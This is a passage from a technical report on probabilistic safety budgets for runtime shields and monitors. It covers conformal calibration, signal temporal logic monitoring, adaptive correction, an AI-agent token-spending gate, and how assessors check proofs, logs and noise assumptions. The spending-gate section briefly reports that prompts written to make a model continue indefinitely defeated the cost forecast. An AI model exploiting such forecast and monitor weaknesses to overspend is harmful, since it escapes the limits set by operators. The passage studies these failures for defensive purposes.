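1. Give each trip a score that grows with the network's error. Here the score is the largest overestimate at any moment of the trip, in metres.
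2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a miss probability α and calculate p = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Take the p-th smallest score as the margin, and subtract it from every estimate on future trips.

With 99 trips and a miss probability of 5%, p is 95. If the new trip is comparable to the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument holds for any network and any distribution of errors, although an inaccurate network gets a wide margin.

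"Comparable" here means exchangeable, so that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent trips under the same conditions satisfy this, but successive control cycles do not, because a network that misestimates the distance in one cycle will probably misestimate it in the next. An hour in fog therefore counts as one example, even though it contains 36,000 cycles.

The shield can break exchangeability. If the designer recorded the trips without a shield, and the shield then changes how the train drives, the new trips no longer resemble the recorded ones. This is less of a problem for a monitor that only raises an alarm, because the monitor doesn't affect the run before its first alarm.

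### What the probability averages over

The 5% is an average over all trips. If a tenth of the trips are foggy and the margin fails only in fog, it fails on half of the foggy trips.

It is also an average over the calibration sets the designer might have recorded. With 19 trips, for example, the margin for a 5% miss probability is the largest of the 19 scores. Some sets of 19 contain only easy trips, and the chance that the true miss probability exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With 999 trips, the true miss probability is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

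For a fixed number of trips, the ordinary union bound still applies to these averages. A policy that chooses its charges as it goes needs a stronger guarantee, because each charge must be valid given the history, which includes the calibration set. The designer can meet this condition with more data. If she uses the largest of 90 scores as the threshold, the true miss probability exceeds 5% with probability 0.95⁹⁰, about 1%. She can then charge the budget 1% once for the calibration set and 5% for each trip.

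### How many examples a budget needs

The margin has to be one of the n scores, so p cannot exceed n. This requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer examples, the method can justify only an infinite margin. The table shows the minimum number of trips for a one-hour run with ten cycles per second. In the middle column, the designer calibrates once, on the worst error of each trip. In the right-hand column, she divides the tolerance equally among the 36,000 cycles and calibrates each cycle separately.

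| Total miss probability | One calibration per trip | Equal shares for 36,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 720,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 36 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 36 billion |

Nineteen one-hour trips take a few days, while 720,000 take 82 years of continuous driving. Calibrating on whole trips removes the factor of 36,000, but a total failure probability of 10⁻⁶ still requires 114 years of driving. These figures are minimums for the average guarantee. A designer who wants a guarantee for her actual calibration set, and splits the 10⁻⁶ equally between the set and the trip, needs about 29 million trips.

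If the noise is Gaussian, allotting an inference a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ requires only a somewhat wider margin, because the Gaussian formula covers errors far rarer than any the designer has seen. Conformal calibration assumes no such formula, so it gives no information about those errors.

The learned part therefore usually uses most of the budget in a system that combines both kinds of inference. Suppose the slope inferences use 10⁻⁷ per trip and the designer calibrates the distance network on 1,000 trips. The network then uses at least 10⁻³, ten thousand times as much. Raising the slope budget a hundredfold would add at most 1% to the total. To reach a small total, the designer would have to keep the network out of the guard and measure the distance another way, such as with beacons beside the track. The controller could still use the network's estimates, since the shield already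 protects against controller errors.

### Predicting violations of a requirement

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal calibration to predict whether a system is about to violate a requirement. The requirement is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities must behave over time, such as "the altitude stays above 750 m for the next 200 time steps". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if the system satisfies the requirement and increases with the distance from a violation. In this example, the robustness value is the lowest altitude during the 200 steps minus 750 m.

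A neural network predicts future states, and the monitor calculates the robustness of the predicted trajectory. In the direct method, the score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, so a high score means the prediction was too optimistic. Calibration gives a margin C, and the monitor declares the system safe only if the predicted robustness exceeds C.

The indirect method calibrates an error margin for the predicted state at each future step and looks for the worst trajectory within all those margins. All H margins have to hold at once, so by the union bound each gets a miss probability of only α/H. The method is therefore more conservative, but it shows which part of a complicated requirement is at risk.

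Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter that pulls up to avoid the ground. They used 5,680 calibration flights, 100 test flights and a tolerance of 5%. The direct margin held in 96 of the 100 test flights, and no flight that either method declared safe broke the requirement. The indirect method divides the 5% among 200 steps, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. With 5,680 flights, p is also 5,680, so the margin at each step was the largest error in the calibration set.

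They also tested a simulated car with two lane-keeping controllers, but had only 200 calibration runs for each. At a tolerated failure probability of 5%, the indirect method could have covered at most ten future steps, and they used only the direct one. Its margin held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. One car strayed too far from the centre of its lane after the monitor had declared it safe.

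The 5% limits the probability that the monitor declares a run safe and is wrong. If the monitor declares only half of all runs safe, up to 10% of those runs could be violations. For a budget, the overall 5% is the right number, because only a wrong declaration can cause harm. But it covers only a single prediction, made at a time fixed in advance, which in the F-16 test was 2.3 seconds into the flight. A monitor that makes a new prediction in every cycle has to allocate part of the budget to each one, or calibrate on the worst error among all predictions in a run.

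### One calibration for the whole trajectory

In later work, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing the tolerance among future steps. They calibrate on a single score for the whole predicted trajectory,

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the prediction error at step t and wₜ is a weight. If R stays below the calibrated limit C, the error at every step t stays below C/wₜ, so one miss probability covers all T steps.

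The weights are necessary because predictions get worse further ahead. With equal weights, the largest error would usually be at the last step, and it would determine the margin at every earlier step too. Cleaveland and colleagues solve an optimisation problem on one part of the calibration data to find the weights that make the limit as small as possible, then calibrate on the rest. Using the same data for both would break exchangeability, because the weights would fit the calibration trajectories better than a new one.

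They compared this single calibration with equal division at a tolerance of 5%, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. For simulated pedestrians, with 20 predictions over 2.5 seconds, the single calibration covered 95.6% of trajectories and equal division covered 99.5%. For the F-16's altitude, with 25 predictions, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. Equal division therefore missed less than 1% of trajectories in both cases, although the designer had allowed 5%, and its margins were wider than necessary. The union bound is loose here because, if the pedestrian turns unexpectedly, all the later predictions are wrong together.

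The gain in precision was larger for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to a longer tail of large errors, which means that tightening the limit from 5% to 0.25% reduces precision more.

### Warning a test pilot

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for pilots testing aircraft whose exact behavior is still uncertain. The monitor has to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. In the simulated case, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, and the flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

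A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three measurements. The monitor compares that prediction with stored examples from unsafe and safe flights. The closer the prediction is to an unsafe example, relative to the nearest safe one, the higher the risk. Feldman and colleagues set the alarm threshold from 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, using the moment 0.25 seconds before each failure.

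The guarantee is per trajectory. Of the trajectories that become unsafe, the monitor fails to warn in time in at most a fraction α. Checking in every cycle does not raise this limit, because a miss requires the monitor to give no alarm at one particular moment, and earlier checks only add chances to give one. Those checks also add chances for false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit.

With 50 unsafe flights, α can be no lower than 1/51, about 2%. Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 and tested on 500 trajectories, and the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen α. Their monitor also raised fewer false alarms than all but one of the alternatives, which compared the predicted acceleration with the 0.5 g limit. That comparison is possible only when the safety limit is a known formula.

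To find how much of the safety budget this monitor uses, the designer multiplies α by the probability that a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. If that probability is one in a thousand, a 2% miss rate means at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ missed warnings per manoeuvre. Multiplying by this probability does not reduce the number of simulations needed to reach a small total, because unsafe examples are rare in the same proportion. A total of 10⁻⁶ would require an α of 10⁻³ and hence 999 unsafe flights. The designer would have to simulate about a million flights to find them, which is about as many examples as she would need if α itself had to be 10⁻⁶.

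### When deployment differs from calibration

A simulator can produce a million flights, but then the calibration examples come from the simulator and the new example from the real world. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends Lindemann and colleagues' methods to this case, assuming that the designer knows an upper limit on how far the simulated and real distributions differ.

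One measure they allow is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most d, an event with probability α − d in the simulator has probability at most α in reality. The designer therefore calibrates for α − d instead of α, and the minimum number of examples becomes 1/(α − d) − 1. With a tolerance of 5% and a shift of 4%, that is 99 examples instead of 19. If the shift is as large as the tolerance, no number of examples is enough.

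This correction fits a safety budget well, since the shift is one more term to subtract from the budget for each trajectory. However, it is hard to justify assuming a small shift. For a total budget of 10⁻⁶, the designer would have to show that the simulator and reality differ by less than one in a million, which she could hardly do without millions of real trips.

Small changes in individual readings can produce a large total variation distance between trajectories. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the standard deviation of the noise in an aircraft's altitude grows from 3 feet to 3.5 feet. The distance is about 7% for a single reading but about 74% for a trajectory of 106 independent readings, because the small differences accumulate and make the two kinds of trajectory easy to tell apart. The correction only has to account for the shift in the scores, which cannot exceed the shift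 in the trajectories and may be much smaller, but the designer then has to estimate it from real-world scores.

### Correcting the margin at run time

Adaptive conformal prediction assumes no limit on the shift. The monitor starts with the target α and changes its current level αₜ after every check:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last margin failed and 0 if it held. After a failure the level drops and the next margin is wider, and after each success it rises a little. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, one failure cancels nine successes, so the failure rate settles near 10% however the world changes.

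In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a collision monitor based on this rule. The monitor predicts a car's positions for the next five steps and raises an alarm if the predicted clearance from obstacles, minus the current margin, is too small. When predictions are badly wrong, the monitor saves the data. An extra predictor is then trained on this data, and the monitor uses whichever predictor best fits the current conditions.

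They tested the monitor on a simulated model car in a corridor and a simulated race car in traffic. The table compares four versions under conditions outside the training data. The model car had lost 5 of its 21 laser range readings, and the race car shared the track with up to five other vehicles instead of one. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

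| Method | Corridor: recall | Corridor: precision | Traffic: recall | Traffic: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Robust calibration | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive with extra predictors | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement in the corridor came from the extra predictors. Their training data covered the same kind of sensor failure, including runs that ended in crashes, which are practical to collect only in a simulator. The robust method's low recall is odd, because its wider margins should produce at least as many alarms as ordinary calibration on the same predictions. The estimated shift alone exceeded the 10% tolerance, so the method's guarantee did not apply.

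The adaptive guarantee applies to the long-run average over time steps. In T steps, the margin can fail at most αT + 1 + α/γ times. With Lin and colleagues' values, that allows 41 failures in 200 steps, the length of the longest corridor run, and 3,621 in an hour at ten steps per second. The failures may also come at the worst moments. In the corridor, the adaptive margins held as often as the theory requires, but the monitor still missed 44% of violations when it ran without the extra predictors.

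A designer cannot use such an average to meet a budget that limits the probability of even one failure. Lowering the target to 10⁻⁶ does not help, because the limit on the number of failures always stays above one. The rule widens the margin only after a failure, which is too late for a train that has passed its stopping point. Adaptive correction can still be useful where a single failure does little harm, or as an extra source of alarms alongside a shield whose guarantee does not depend on it.

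### A spending gate for AI agents

The same choice between a limit per action and a limit per run appears outside robotics, in Besanson's spending gate for AI agents, where failure means overspending. The gate adds a margin to each action's forecast cost in tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and permits the action only if the total fits within the remaining allowance.

With a conformal margin, the probability that an action uses more than the remaining allowance is at most α. Over K actions, the expected number of such breaches is at most Kα, so the probability of at least one is also at most Kα. Besanson counts only admitted actions in K. Counting refused actions too is safer, because the calibration covers all proposed actions and the gate may admit those with the least accurate forecasts.

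This limit is weak for long tasks. In 3,000 recorded runs of a coding agent, the median length was 61 turns. If each turn is one action and α is 5%, the limit allows an average of about three breaches in a run of median length. To hold the chance of any breach to 5% over 61 actions, the operator would need an α of about 0.08% and at least 1,219 calibration examples.

Besanson found that the conformal margin, an option in the software, stayed within half a percentage point of its target on the real chatbot conversations where the Gaussian margin fell short. He assigned each conversation entirely to calibration or to testing, because turns from the same conversation are not independent.

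In simulations with a tight allowance and a 5% tolerance, no admitted action exceeded the allowance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an action can exceed the allowance only when little of it remains. The forecast failed completely on prompts written to make the model continue indefinitely. The gate admitted every one, and they used 3.8 times the admitted bound. An attacker breaks exchangeability by deliberately choosing the next example.

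The main text of Besanson's paper gives a time-uniform limit of σ√(2k ln(1/α)) on cumulative spending above the forecast after k actions, assuming the forecast errors have standard deviation σ and no average bias. This limit is too low to hold at all times because it omits a logarithmic term, derived in the paper's appendix, that grows with k. With Gaussian errors, a long enough run is certain to exceed the limit. After 61 actions with α = 0.05, the printed limit is 19σ, while the normal-mixture boundary with ρ = 10 is 24σ.

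The bound also requires the errors to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and Besanson reports that the real forecast errors do not support this assumption. He recommends a version of the bound that adapts to the observed variance and needs a limit on the size of each error. An operator can enforce this limit by capping the length of the model's replies. If she can also count the input tokens before the call, the cap gives a worst-case cost for each action, and a gate that reserves this amount cannot overspend.

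## Checking that the budget is honoured

A train whose safety budget is wrong by a factor of a thousand may run for years before anyone notices. If the real probability of relying on a false bound is 10⁻⁴ per trip instead of 10⁻⁷, a train that makes 20 trips a day will rely on one less than once a year on average, and most false bounds do not lead to a crash. Tests can therefore reveal only gross errors, so an independent assessor of the safety claim has to depend mainly on proofs and on records of what the monitor did.

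### Rechecking the proofs

Feng and colleagues' compiler turns each shield specification into a list of statements to prove. Their case studies have 32 such statements: seven cover both train experiments, six cover the robot at the river and 19 cover the aircraft. Four of the seven train statements are the general requirements on the invariant, the available actions and the bounds, and the other three justify the three ways of obtaining a bound on the slope.

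Five of the 32 proofs needed more than trivial human guidance, one for the train's invariant and four for the aircraft. The proof software, KeYmaera X, rechecks all 32 in about two minutes on a laptop. Feng and colleagues published the proofs with their code, so an assessor can repeat the check.

She also has to confirm that the proved statements are about the shield that is running. In the aircraft study, one pair of conditions seems to be joined by "and" in the printed specification but by "or" in the matching proof statement. This is harmless because the proof covers the broader case, but the reverse mismatch would leave some cases unproved.

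The 32 proofs do not cover the software that does the accounting. Feng and colleagues wrote their software in Python and report no proof that it is correct. Rounding can make even the subtraction of charges fail. Suppose a controller stores a budget of 10⁻⁶ in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and each charge is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Every result rounds back to 10⁻⁶, so the budget never shrinks. The designer can avoid this by counting charges as whole multiples of a tiny unit, such as 10⁻¹⁶.

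The guard also assumes that the next decision comes at most T seconds later. In the published experiments, the shield added an average of 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step, far less than the one-second cycle. But these figures are averages measured on a large server, and an assessor needs to know the longest delay on the train's own computer.

### What the log has to show

A log can show whether the monitor followed the rules on a particular trip. For each control cycle, it should contain:

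- the information the policy received, and the inferences it requested
- the charge, the readings and the weights for each inference
- the budget before and after, including every inference the monitor skipped
- the resulting bounds, the controller's proposal and the action the train took
- the time of each of these events.

The assessor can replay the whole trip from these entries. She adds up the charges, recalculates each margin, and checks that no reading appears in more than one cycle. She also checks that the monitor skipped exactly the inferences that did not fit the remaining budget.

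It is harder to show that the policy never had access to the values of unused readings, because its requests may look reasonable either way. The best evidence is a design in which the policy runs separately and cannot read the memory that holds those values. The assessor can test this separation by replacing the unused readings in a logged cycle with other numbers and rerunning the policy with the same random seed. If the requests change, the policy had access to the values.

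That test would miss a leak outside the software, such as a supply voltage that flickers when a reading is bad. A statistical check can catch some of these leaks. If the policy picks the lowest of twenty readings each time, those readings will average 1.87σ below their batch means, where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise, and ten inferences are enough to make the difference obvious.

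The assessor should run such checks after the trip, because results that reached the policy or the controller during the trip would reveal information about readings that the monitor has not yet used.

### Why testing cannot confirm a small budget

If trips are independent and each has probability p of a crash, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trips without a crash, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. To confirm that p is at most 10⁻⁷, she needs about 30 million trips without a crash. A hundred trains that each make 20 trips a day would take 41 years to make that many, and a single crash would raise the requirement to 47 million trips.

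*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix, do not remove the need for this testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability are scientifically justified.

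*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, the standard's most demanding level, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

One reply is that an assessor rarely starts from complete ignorance. Suppose the proofs and reviews make her 99% sure that the shield has no flaw that could ever cause a crash. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability of a flaw that causes crashes just rarely enough to have gone unnoticed in the trips so far. After about 37,000 trips without a crash, Bayes' rule then puts the chance of a crash on the next trip at 10⁻⁷ at most. If she is only 90% sure, she needs about 393,000 trips. Both numbers are far below 30 million, but the trips provide little support for the initial 99%. The proofs can support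 it only for the parts they cover, which do not include the sensor.

Simulation can also supply more trips. Feng and colleagues needed four to six hours for a typical training run of 400,000 steps. At that speed, 30 million trips of 100 steps would take about four years on one machine, or two weeks on a hundred. But the simulator draws its noise from the distribution the designer assumed, so it can reveal a bug in the accounting but not a difference between that distribution and the real sensor's behaviour.

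### What happened with larger budgets

Crashes should become common enough to count if the budget is large enough. Feng and colleagues repeated the Versatile Train experiment with budgets from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ per trip. The table shows the results for the poor sensor on the gradual slope, averaged over three training runs. Each run contained at least 4,000 trips. The second column gives the average number of those trips on which the budget permits a false bound.

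| Budget per trip | False-bound trips permitted per 4,000 | Crashes per training run | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 400 | 124 ± 38 | 10.2 ± 0.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 9.4 ± 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 0 | 9.4 ± 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 0 | 9.1 ± 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000004 | 0 | 8.6 ± 0.4 |

The number of crashes stayed within the limit at every budget. At 10⁻³, the average of 0.3 corresponds to one crash in three runs. Crashes fell sharply between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, which is good evidence, even with only three runs, that the budget affects safety as intended.

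At the three smallest budgets, however, a correct shield and a badly flawed one would probably both have produced no crashes. If the real risk at a budget of 10⁻⁷ were a hundred times the budget, the chance of seeing no crash in 12,000 trips would still be 89%. If every trip were as short as 24 steps, the three runs would contain about 50,000 trips, and the chance would be 61%.

At a budget of 10⁻¹, the shielded train crashed at least as often as the unshielded one, which averaged 94 crashes per training run. The difference is within the variation between runs, but the shield's failure to help at all is surprising. One possible reason is that the shield normally prevents the crashes from which a controller would learn when not to accelerate. The controller then depends on the shield to block unsafe acceleration, which is dangerous when the shield's bounds are often false.

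The number of crashes also depends heavily on the sensor. With the accurate sensor, there were none even at 10⁻¹. Its false bounds are usually wrong by only about a thousandth of a metre per second squared, which rarely matters. In the fixed-track experiment, the train did not crash even with a total budget of 1, which guarantees nothing. The Hoeffding margins there were so wide that an average of twenty readings would have had to err by about seven standard deviations to exceed them. A lack of crashes is therefore weak evidence that the budget is honoured. Counting false bounds is better, and an assessor can do this in a simulator or on a surveyed track.

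### When the assumptions about noise fail

The charges are correct only if the noise matches the assumptions made about it. The table shows how several departures from those assumptions change the probability of failure for an inference with a charge of 10⁻⁷, for which the Gaussian margin is 5.2 standard deviations. The probabilities are calculated assuming that the slope has not changed and that the allowance for drift gives no extra protection.

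| Departure from the assumptions | Actual probability of a false bound | Multiple of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| True σ is 1.2 times the assumed value | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 70 |
| One reading in a thousand has five times the usual σ (single reading) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between successive errors (mean of 20) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive errors (mean of 20) | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,000 |
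| Correlation of 0.05 between all errors (mean of 20) | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |

In the first row, the designer has understated the noise by a sixth, so her margin covers only 4.3 true standard deviations instead of 5.2. She can easily detect the error from readings taken where she knows the slope. A thousand independent readings determine σ to within about 2%, and a sensor delivers them in under two minutes at ten per second. The train should be moving during the test, since a parked train does not vibrate.

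A more general test is to repeat the monitor's calculations on recorded data with a much larger charge. With a charge of 1%, about 100 of every 10,000 margins should fail. About 260 fail if σ is 1.2 times the assumed value, and about 820 of 10,000 twenty-reading margins fail if successive errors have a correlation of 0.5. The test doesn't assume which part of the noise model is wrong, and it uses no real budget because the train never relies on the results.

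The check does not reveal problems confined to the far tail. In the second row of the table, one reading in a thousand is unusually noisy, perhaps because of a loose connector. With a charge of 1%, about 103 of 10,000 margins would fail, which is indistinguishable from the expected 100. But at a charge of 10⁻⁷, the bound is false 1,500 times as often as it should be.

To check a charge of 10⁻⁷ directly, the assessor needs 30 million independent readings with no error beyond the margin. At ten readings per second, this takes 35 days on a test track, which is far more practical than making 30 million trips. However, if a trip has 100 inferences and a total budget of 10⁻⁷, each inference has a charge of 10⁻⁹, and checking that takes nearly ten years at the same rate. The result also applies only to the temperatures, speeds and sensors in the test.

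Old logs can also expose errors in the track model. If σ is 0.1 m/s² and the slope term changes by at most 0.0025 m/s² per metre, two readings taken 30 m apart should differ by more than 0.81 m/s² in a given direction at most once in ten million pairs. A few larger differences in a week of logs would mean that the sensor or the assumed slope limit is wrong.

### Why successive readings may share an error

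Averaging cancels correlated errors less than independent ones. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 for consecutive readings and halves with each further step, the average of twenty readings has 2.8 times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. The margin then covers only 3.1 true standard deviations.

The standard test compares each error with the next one. With 400 readings, it estimates the correlation to within about 0.05, so it easily detects a correlation of 0.5. But it can miss a small error that persists for a whole trip, because the calculation usually subtracts the trip's average first, which removes the error. The last row of the table shows that even a correlation of 0.05 between all readings raises the probability of a false bound a thousandfold. A better test takes averages of twenty readings from many different trips, on track where the true slope is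 known, and checks that the variance of these averages is σ²/20.

Camera images are especially likely to share errors. At 30 frames per second, twenty frames take two thirds of a second, and a train at 30 m/s moves only 20 m in that time. The frames therefore show almost the same scene, in the same light and through the same dirty lens. A neural network that misjudges the distance in all of them may also give no warning, because networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as Schotschneider and colleagues note.

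If successive frames have a correlation of 0.9, averaging twenty of them reduces noise less than averaging two independent ones. A margin calculated for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, assuming independent frames, then fails about 6% of the time. The designer can use frames that are further apart, but errors caused by fog or dirt may outlast any practical gap. For those errors, she has to treat the whole trip as one example, as in conformal calibration.

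The same problem affects test data. Kläs and colleagues name correlation between examples as a threat to a test's validity. Suppose the 100,000 images in their stop-sign example came from videos, with fifty frames of each sign. If the network always gets all fifty frames right or all fifty wrong, the test has only 2,000 independent examples. Even with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence would be 0.46%, more than twice the target of 0.2%.

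### Signals with a common cause

The aircraft study deducts 10⁻⁸ from its budget for identifying a compliant intruder, which assumes that the two signals, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁴, fail independently. If 1% of the errors have a cause that affects both signals, the probability that both are wrong rises to about 10⁻⁶, ten times the entire budget of 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

To show with 95% confidence that the second signal is wrong in at most 1% of the cases where the first is wrong, the assessor must observe 300 errors of the first signal, with the second correct each time. If the first signal's error rate is 10⁻⁴, this takes about three million encounters with non-compliant intruders and shows that the joint probability of error is at most 10⁻⁶. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million encounters, and lowering it to 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million.

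Butler and Finelli found the same problem with a common method of making software tolerate faults, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can justify at very high levels of reliability. Their earlier paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, adds that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom.

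The assessor can still look for shared causes directly by tracing both signals back through their antennas, clocks, power supplies and software, and causing a fault in each shared part to see whether both signals fail. If she cannot rule out a shared cause, the designer has to include its probability in the charge. With a 1% share, the charge would be just over 10⁻⁶, and the monitor would have to skip the inference.

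### The objection that a tiny budget gives false precision

Reducing the probability of an inference error barely lowers a train's total risk when weak brakes or a faulty sensor are far more likely. Suppose those other causes have a combined probability of 10⁻³ per trip. Reducing the inference budget from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ then lowers the total risk by only about 1%. Quoting 10⁻⁷ as the risk of the train would understate it by a factor of about ten thousand.

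Even the part of the risk that the budget covers may shrink less than the calculation suggests. With the loose connector from the earlier example, cutting the failure probability allotted to a single reading by a factor of ten thousand, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, lowers the real probability of a false bound by a factor of only about eight, from about 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Feng and colleagues similarly argue that the guarantees of shields based on Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that are nearly impossible to validate by experiment. Gaussian processes describe an unknown function through statistical assumptions about its shape. Feng and colleagues' own limits on the slope are easier to check, since an engineer can compare them with a survey of the track. But much the same criticism applies to their Gaussian noise model when it has to hold more than five standard deviations from the mean.

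The main reply is that a separate budget for inference makes clear which risks it leaves out. The shield specification must state the braking rate, the limits on the slope, the noise distribution and the independence of the errors, so an assessor can examine each one. Without that list, she might not think to ask whether successive errors are correlated. After a crash, the log also helps her determine whether the monitor broke its rules, relied on an unlucky reading or worked from a false assumption.

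A small budget also widens Gaussian margins only a little, and the wider margins give some protection against errors in the noise model, though nobody can say exactly how much.

The objection is therefore a good reason to change how designers report the budget, but a weak reason to enlarge it. Kläs and colleagues recommend including the other sources of failure in the same sum, because omitting them can make a system look safer than it is. In addition to the numerical target, they require developers to argue that they have avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable, because a system can meet an undemanding target even when its developers could have done more. They also advise against giving numerical credit to advanced detectors of unfamiliar conditions, since no test set can represent everything unfamiliar. Such a detector may still be worth installing as a last line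 of defence.
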